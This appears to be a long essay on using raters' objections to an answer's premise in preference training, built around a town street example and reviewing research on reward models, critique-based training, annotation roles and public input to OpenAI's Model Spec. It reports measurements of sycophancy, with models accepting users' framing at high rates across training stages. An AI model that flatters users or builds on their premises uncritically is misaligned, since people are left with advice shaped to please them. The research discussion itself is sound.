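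Sparrow's second reward model, which judged conversations against 23 written rules, may be more useful for rejected premises. One rule was "Do not make assumptions about the user". Raters tried to make Sparrow break a given rule and recorded whether it did. The reward model learned to answer the question "Did Sparrow follow the rule?" The question included the text of the rule, so one model could handle every rule.

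A developer could replace the rule with a sentence from a rater and ask, "Does this answer take for granted that Main Street is there to get cars through quickly?" That would help find the same premise in thousands of other answers. This extension is untested, and it would be hardest for premises that the answer never states, as in answer A.

### When no explanation fits the feedback

Robotics researchers have studied how a machine should learn from feedback that it can't explain. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carried a cup to a table. The robot's model covered three things that people might care about, which were efficient movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. The robot had to estimate how much weight a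 person gave to each. If the person wanted the cup kept away from their body, no weighting of those three was right.

Most such robots assume that people choose movements with a low cost, apart from a fixed amount of error. In this model, the probability of a movement is proportional to

exp(−k × cost)

where k is 0 for someone who moves at random and very large for someone who never makes a mistake. Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate k along with the weights. If the person's movement looks sensible under some weighting, k comes out high for that weighting. If it looks odd under all of them, k comes out low everywhere. They call this estimate situational confidence, and use it to control how much the robot learns from a correction:

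new weights = old weights − step size × p × change in features

The features are the things the robot measures, such as distance from the table, and p is the probability that the robot's list of features can explain the correction. If p is 1, the robot learns as usual. If p is 0.25, it makes a quarter of the usual change, and if p is 0, it ignores the correction. A more careful system could also stop and ask the person what they meant.

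In a study with 12 people, the researchers compared this cautious rule with one under which the robot always learned at full strength. When people corrected something outside the robot's list, the cautious rule kept the robot from learning the wrong lesson and led to significantly better behaviour, but the robot still did not learn what they meant. When they corrected something on the list, the two rules did about equally well. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the cautious rule, but they did not feel that the robot understood them better.

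This method would fail on the shopkeeper's vote for A. A reward model that has learned that people like short answers would predict his choice, so its confidence would stay high. Bobu and colleagues found a similar problem when they used a different starting position and asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies. Some of the paths also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that the laptop was what mattered.

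Many varied votes would give the method more evidence. If the shopkeeper rejected polished plans for faster traffic and accepted clumsy plans for wider pavements, no weighting of clarity, length and accuracy would explain his votes well. A developer could then ask him what was missing. But a careless rater's votes would be just as hard to explain, and Bobu and colleagues say their method can't tell a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of how people behave. They also expect misfits to be harder to detect when the learner can consider more explanations, which is a problem for reward models built on large neural networks.

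### Turning an objection into a new answer

In a written objection, a rater can explain what was wrong and sometimes what they want instead, which the other methods don't capture. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges methods for using such critiques by how much of the wording they keep. Some train the model on the question, the full critique and the revised answer. Others reduce the critique to a single score, which would lose the shopkeeper's reason again.

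CH-Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their before-and-after pairs, which came from raters' comments on passages they disliked. Four people then compared its answers with those of models trained in other ways. The model had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary choices between two answers. A gap of that size means winning about 73% of the time. The test was small, with 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points. Still, it is good evidence that comments can be more useful for training than choices alone.

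When a critique rejects a premise, the model needs to answer the question again from the new premise. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* includes a prompt that tells a model to apply a critique, change nothing else, and not answer the question. That is a sensible way to fix a wrong date, but if the critique is "The street shouldn't be for cars", such an edit might delete the turning lane from answer A and leave the retimed signals.

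The model must also learn to write the better answer the first time, before anyone objects. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that this doesn't happen by itself. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations with feedback, the model's revised answers improved but its first answers barely did. They tested two remedies:

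- **Self-distillation:** The model writes an answer, reads a critique and writes a revision. Training then makes the revision more likely as a first answer to the original question, with no critique in view.
- **Feedback modelling:** The model also learns to predict the critique. It can then criticise its own draft when no one else is there to do so.

Both remedies beat strong baselines on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. These results are encouraging, but the critiques came from an automated judge, and most of the tasks had a correct answer. Creative writing is the closest to Main Street because it has no correct answer.

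In self-distillation, the training signal is the revision's score minus the average score of the first answers. Song and colleagues chose this baseline because comparing revisions only with one another gives no signal when all of them are equally good. In the Main Street example, the signal depends on whose scores are used. With the shopkeeper's scores, the first answers average −1.5 and the revision, C, gets 2, so the signal is 3.5 and training makes C more likely. But if the scores come from a reward model trained on feedback from people like the commuter, the first answers average 1.5 and C gets −1. The signal is then −2.5, and training makes C less likely even though it met the objection.

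An automated judge might make the same mistake, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges often fail to recognise fixes unless they see the complaint. The rater who objected should therefore decide whether the new answer succeeded, as in step 6 of the proposed form. A developer could turn the shopkeeper's record into training data like this:

1. Store C as better than A and as better than B, since he accepted C and rejected the others.
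2. Attach these comparisons to the original question, without his objection, so the model has to learn what to write before anyone complains.
3. Ask him to compare C with A+, the improved plan for faster traffic, and store that choice too.
4. Keep some questions about other streets and some unrelated questions out of training, and use them to test what the model has learned.

Step 3 matters because C may differ from A in more than its premise. If new answers are usually longer and better written than the ones they replace, a reward model could learn to prefer length and polish. A+ is as polished as C, so a preference between them is more likely to reflect the premise. Step 4 tests how broadly the model applies what it learned. We might want the assistant to consider pedestrians when asked about another town, but not when asked for a pasta recipe.

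The survey also warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even the wrong ones. For example, someone might object that answer A "assumes the town has a Main Street" when the town plainly has one. The training data should include mistaken objections like this, along with answers that politely keep the premise.

### Separating a bad premise from a bad answer

Written premises could also help fix a flaw in the outside-option model. That model assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of the existing ones. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a group in which half prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets half the votes. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' votes and leave "dog" at a half, but a model with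 this assumption predicts a third for each option.

The model can underestimate how many people will vote "neither" when several answers share a premise they reject. Suppose answer A is a plan for faster traffic on a street. Half the residents reject the premise that the street should be for cars, and the other half accept the plan. If A is the only answer on offer, "neither" gets 50% of the votes and A's score is 0. If a near-copy of A with the same score is added, the model predicts that "neither" will fall to 33%, and with nine near-copies in addition to A it predicts 9%. But the residents who reject A's premise would reject the near-copies too, so "neither" should stay at 50%.

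The flaw distorts training as well as predictions. If "neither" still gets 50% of the votes when A appears beside its near-copy, the model can fit those votes only by lowering both scores to −0.69. A's score would then depend on how many similar answers were on the form.

Xu and colleagues found a stronger version of this in an experiment that compared four answers at a time, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Even if a large majority preferred GPT-4's style, the reward model could score GPT-3.5's answers higher. For example, if 70% of people prefer GPT-4's style and split their votes evenly among its three answers, each gets about 23%, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The problem is much milder when raters choose between two answers. But adding "neither" turns a pair into a three-way choice, in which two of the options may share a premise. Rho and Lee acknowledge that their model would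 need to change to handle similar alternatives.

One possible change is a nested choice model, in which people choose in stages. The version below is a proposal, and nobody has tested it. The rater first decides whether the premise shared by A and B is acceptable. If it isn't, the rater chooses "neither" however good the answers are. If it is, the rater chooses among A, B and "neither" as in Rho and Lee's model. Let s be the probability that a rater accepts the premise, and let q(A) and q(B) be the quality scores that people who accept it would give. Then

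P(neither) = (1 − s) + s / (1 + exp(q(A)) + exp(q(B)))

The first part covers people like the shopkeeper, and the second covers people like the taxpayer. (Economists have a standard nested model for groups of similar options, but it would let a good enough answer make up for any premise, which contradicts the definition of a premise-level rejection.)

Suppose 60% of raters accept the premise, and they score A and B at 2 and 1. The formula gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.09, so 45% of raters choose "neither". Rho and Lee's model can match that figure by giving both answers lower scores. But if a skilled planner then improves both answers by 3 points, Rho and Lee's model predicts that rejections will fall to 4%. The nested model predicts that they will fall only to 40%, because the raters who reject the premise will still choose "neither".

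That gives developers a way to estimate s. They could show raters several versions of the same plan, from poor to excellent, and check whether the rate of "neither" votes stops falling as the plans improve. Some of the remaining votes might come from people who reject everything, so the developers should compare this rate with the rate on everyday questions that have no disputed premise. The rater's explanation would help too, since someone who ticks "the answers' premise" on the proposed form has reported rejecting it at the first stage.

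When two answers have different premises, as A and C do, the model would need to allow for people who accept both premises, only one, or neither. It would also need to know which answers share a premise. A model like Sparrow's rule checker could group the answers by premise, using the sentences that raters write. This extra complexity is worthwhile only if the simpler model is clearly worse at predicting votes it hasn't seen.

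### Why better preference data may not be enough

All of these methods change preference data or how a model learns from it, but sycophancy is largely in place before preference training. Yang and colleagues traced it through SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. On three tests, the models were at least 92% as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

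One of the tests was ELEPHANT. This is how often each model accepted the user's framing in requests for personal advice:

| Stage of training | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw language model | 80% | 86% | 84% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| After preference training | 94% | 81% | 96% |
| Finished model | 95% | 82% | 96% |

Human answers accepted the framing 63% of the time. The raw models, which had not yet seen any example answers or ratings, accepted it far more often. They also produced a lot of garbled text, and SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 had even higher rates when only coherent answers were counted, at 91% and 94%. So supervised fine-tuning may not have increased framing acceptance in those two models.

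Raters' choices alone can't explain these numbers. A model that continues a text naturally tends to build on the text's premises, which would explain why the habit appears so early. Supervised fine-tuning then reinforces the habit with many examples. Yang and colleagues estimate that the three models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in that stage as in preference training.

Preferences may still have had an indirect influence, because much of the supervised fine-tuning data was written by other AI models that had already been through preference training. The study also covers only small models, and it doesn't show when a model learns to assume, without being told, that Main Street is for cars.

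The results for OLMo 3 suggest that preference data can help. Preference training reduced its framing acceptance by about 8 points on advice requests, and by 17 points on Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The other two models changed much less, so the effect probably depends on what the comparisons contain. Cheng and colleagues also failed to change a small Llama model with pairs chosen for their framing, which suggests that preference training won't always work.

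The earlier stages matter partly because preference training starts from the model they produce. With the shopkeeper's scores, the best policy writes C about 37% of the time if the model starts at 2%. If better examples in supervised fine-tuning had raised the starting point to 20%, with A and B at 40% each, the same scores would bring C to 88%. The model would also write C more often when developers generate candidate answers, so more raters could choose it.

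A developer who wants to act on rejected premises should therefore also use them in supervised fine-tuning. The example answers could include C and answers that ask the resident what the street is for before recommending anything. The developer should also measure framing again after the last stage of training. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training.

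## Whose objections to a premise should change the model?

A developer should keep or drop a factual premise based on the evidence for it, whether one rater objects or hundreds do. When a premise is a matter of values, as on Main Street, the number of objectors matters more, and so does how the developer found them. Even then, the assistant can often stop assuming an aim without adopting the objector's.

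### Three objections with the same label

Suppose three people fill in the proposed form, and each chooses "the answers' premise".

- The shopkeeper rejects the premise that Main Street is there to get cars through quickly.
- An engineer rejects the premise that the town controls the traffic signals. She writes that Main Street is a state highway and that the state sets the timings.
- A retired driver is judging two answers about pedestrian safety. Both take for granted that a faster car is more likely to kill someone it hits, and he rejects that.

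All three might accept the new answer at step 6, so their records would look alike. But anyone can check who controls the signals, and if the engineer is right, the developer should correct the premise. The driver is wrong, because strong evidence links impact speed to deaths. If the developer stored the driver's preferred answer as the better one, the assistant would learn to give worse safety advice. At most, the driver's objection is a reason to explain the evidence. No measurement can settle the shopkeeper's objection.

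Some premises combine fact and value. "The traffic problem" presupposes that drivers face delays and that the delays are bad enough to need fixing, but only the delays can be measured. A reviewer, rather than the rater, should separate the two parts, because raters may mistake a factual claim for an opinion or an opinion for a fact.

### What are raters for?

How much an objection should count also depends on why the developer is asking for feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have: extension, evidence and authority.

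**Extension** means that raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. If the designers accept the premise that the shopkeeper rejects, they can overrule him. Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project as extension. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time were less likely to be chosen as raters, so the shopkeeper might not have been hired. But if the designers don't want the assistant to take contested aims for granted, he has found a mistake that they would want to fix.

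Raters provide **evidence** when they tell the designers something the designers don't know, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. The shopkeeper may be a good source on how many of his customers arrive on foot. But he is only one resident, so the developer would need to ask many more to learn what the town wants.

**Authority** means that raters have some right to decide, whether or not the designers agree. A lone rater has no such right. Coyne suggests that a group could acquire it, as a sort of "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers consent to be bound. In the Main Street case, it is also hard to decide whom the group should represent. A national sample might reasonably decide how an assistant should discuss streets in general, but it has little claim to decide what one town's street is for. The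 town's residents have a better claim, but few of them are likely to be raters.

Coyne chooses between these roles according to the question being judged. If it has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, raters should supply evidence, so the developer should check what the engineer and the driver say. If reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing settles the matter, he thinks either the designers or a representative group can decide. The shopkeeper's dispute is of the second kind, so a good argument isn't enough to decide it in his favor, and the designers can't dismiss his objection as an error.

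### Did the rater give a personal view?

A developer also needs to know what instructions the rater received. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a belief set out in guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which they report their own beliefs.

They tested the difference with 60 people, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Each group of 20 had different instructions:

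| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Giving raters the short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their personal feelings. A developer that tells raters only to pick "the more helpful answer" is therefore probably collecting the raters' own views, even if it wanted them to apply the company's.

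In a prescriptive project, the shopkeeper's objection suggests that he misapplied the guidelines or that they have a gap. In a descriptive project, the objection is part of what the developer set out to collect, though it could still be a mistake. High agreement under detailed guidelines doesn't show that raters accept the guidelines' assumptions. If the guidelines defined the better plan as the one that moves more cars, the shopkeeper could apply them perfectly and still disagree with every label he gave. He would need a separate place to object, such as the form's "rating task" option.

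Prescriptive guidelines have the advantage that outsiders can read them and challenge the belief they contain. Descriptive annotation needs far more raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds per item. With the three to five raters that many preference datasets use, one objection shows that a view exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

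### What a single winner leaves out

The developer may not have to choose between the shopkeeper's premise and the commuter's, because many people might accept answers based on either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a project keeps only the most popular answer. In their example, a person could date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

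The team had a language model generate prompts from topics in Malaysian online discussions, and three AI models answered each one. The answers were meant to agree, disagree or take a balanced position, but didn't always do so. For each of the 107 prompts, three of the twenty Malaysian participants judged each answer separately as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. This produced 321 sets of judgments.

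On 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers had majority support, meaning at least two of the three people accepted each one. Keeping a single winner would have discarded the others. Answers in the third position won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. This gap depends partly on how the team broke ties, since 44 prompts had no single most popular answer.

The 79% shows that people found most answers acceptable, but not that the answers represented different framings. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If every judgment had been an independent 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence of different framings. On whether to use Malay in a private company, for example, participants accepted both a practical answer about corporate life and one about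 national identity.

Participants rejected all three answers in only 6 of the 321 sets. That may be because the answers were meant to differ, which gave most people something to accept. This count doesn't show how often people would reject three answers that shared a premise.

### Four ways to respond to an objection

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reward | The premise is false, or almost everyone rejects it | Every user gets one side's view |
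| Offer several framings | People disagree about values and the main positions are known | Answers become long, or give a false claim equal standing |
| Ask the user | The user can reasonably choose the aim | Questions become tiresome, and other people affected have no say |
| Revise the written rules | The same kind of objection comes up on many topics | The rule is vague, or the model doesn't follow it |

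Changing the reward suits the engineer's objection, but for the shopkeeper's it can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 60% of raters prefer C, the plan for wider pavements, to A, the plan for faster traffic. The Bradley-Terry model then scores C 0.41 higher than A. If the assistant starts out writing each plan half the time, the best policy writes C 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% of the time when β is 0.1. At the lower β, the commuter's premise, rather than the shopkeeper's, would almost disappear.

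**Offering several framings** avoids this. In an example from *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a parent asked OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking for help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". The model suggested words for parents who affirm same-sex relationships and for parents with traditional religious beliefs. An assistant could likewise outline one plan for faster traffic and another for a quieter street. It shouldn't do this for the retired driver, because presenting his mistake as one of two perspectives would mislead people about safety.

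**Asking the user** can be combined with this. GPT-5-Thinking also asked the parent to describe their beliefs and what they hoped to achieve. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about a user's goals and ask questions where appropriate. But a question can rest on the same premise as a bad answer. "Do you want to cut delays at rush hour or all day?" still assumes that the town wants to cut delays. The user may also be the commuter, who would choose faster traffic on a street where someone else has a shop.

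**Revising the rules** could cover all such cases with one instruction, such as "When advice depends on a contested aim, say what the aim is." I would start there for Main Street, since the assistant could then add, "This assumes the town wants faster traffic. If it would rather have more people on foot, the advice changes." The commuter could read that in a few seconds, and the shopkeeper's neighbours would learn what they would be agreeing to.

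### Public input on OpenAI's rules

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to use public opinion to revise the rules in its Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, explained the ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. Participants didn't read the whole Model Spec.

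OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model both drafted changes to address the disagreements, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

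LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an article by a company that sells access to chatbots, summarises the main decisions:

- **Adopted:** OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic.
- **Declined:** Many participants wanted more tailored political content, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
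- **Deferred:** Participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI wanted more research and product work first.

This shows that public input can change a developer's written rules, though the change that LLMBase reports was a clarification. The 80% agreement is weak evidence about rejected premises because it comes from rankings alone. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised their views in them. Step 6 of the proposed form is meant to catch that kind of misunderstanding.

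The criteria that participants wrote come closer to recording a premise. Hitzig and colleagues published about 15,000 criteria from the exercise, in a full version and a shorter one with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a request for relevant Islamic context and a request to leave out moral or religious commentary. The short version includes neither. The researchers warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Yet both versions matched the crowd's overall ranking of new answers about equally well (76% for the short version and 75% for the full one). A developer who looked only at that test would see no harm in dropping unusual objections.

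### Should developers keep control of premises?

Coyne gives two reasons for leaving decisions to developers. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, especially its style, and keeping control makes clear who is responsible when the product does harm. OpenAI's decision on political content suggests a third reason. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a tailored political message that looks harmless on its own can do harm when sent in large numbers.

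The main objection to letting developers decide is that a few people the public didn't choose would be settling contested questions for everyone else. Coyne calls this a risk of elitism and paternalism, and thinks developers should seek binding public input on political controversies. Developers are also badly placed to notice a premise that they all share. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone can't determine how a model should trade off values. Skill at building models can't determine that either.

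One worry about giving the public more control is that most people know little about any particular issue. *What are human values* (2024) describes a trial that partly eases this worry. A representative sample of 500 Americans considered three divisive prompts, including one about abortion advice. The top values often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought such advice, although nobody had designated them as experts. About 89% of participants thought the result was fair. Three prompts are too few to show that this would work in general, and people can be satisfied with a poor decision.

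Coyne warns that a developer can appear to hand responsibility to its raters while keeping the important decisions for itself. OpenAI didn't mislead people in this way, because it was open about its internal review and about what it turned down. But participants only gave it evidence about their preferences and had no authority over the result. OpenAI also decides whether the public can submit feedback. It says that feedback forms have contributed to many changes in the Model Spec, but according to OpenAI's page *The Model Spec Feedback*, the form there is now closed.

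Developers have the strongest case for control over safety limits and the weakest over premises like the one on Main Street. A company that could be blamed for mass political manipulation has good reason to keep the final say over limits on it. The company has no comparable stake in whether a town prefers cars or pavements, so it should leave that choice to the town's residents.

### When an organised group objects

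People who object to a premise can organise others to object too. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and in one month 200 of them object to the premise that streets are for cars. A campaign then persuades 300 other users to submit the same objection ten times each. The campaign now accounts for 94% of the 3,200 objections. Counting each account once would reduce its share to 60%, but its members could open more accounts.

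A random sample is much harder to flood. If the developer asked 1,000 of the million users, chosen at random, it would expect to reach 0.3 members of the campaign. The developer can still use the open channel to discover premises that nobody at the company had noticed, and use the sample to estimate how many people reject them. This also fits Coyne's account of authority, since people who volunteer an objection aren't a representative group, however many there are.

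The way a project combines ratings can also limit a campaign's influence. For the full set of criteria, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. At the same average rating, 10,000 people count only ten times as much as one. They didn't design this rule to stop campaigns, and it wouldn't help much if members each worded the objection differently, because each version could count as a separate criterion.

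An organised group can also be right. If a disability organisation asks its members to report answers that treat wheelchair users as inspiring for going shopping, the developer should examine the premise rather than discard the reports as spam. A random sample could miss the problem, since a group that makes up 0.1% of users would have about one person in a sample of 1,000. The developer should therefore recruit extra people from groups that a premise could harm, and report their feedback separately so that the overall results don't hide it.
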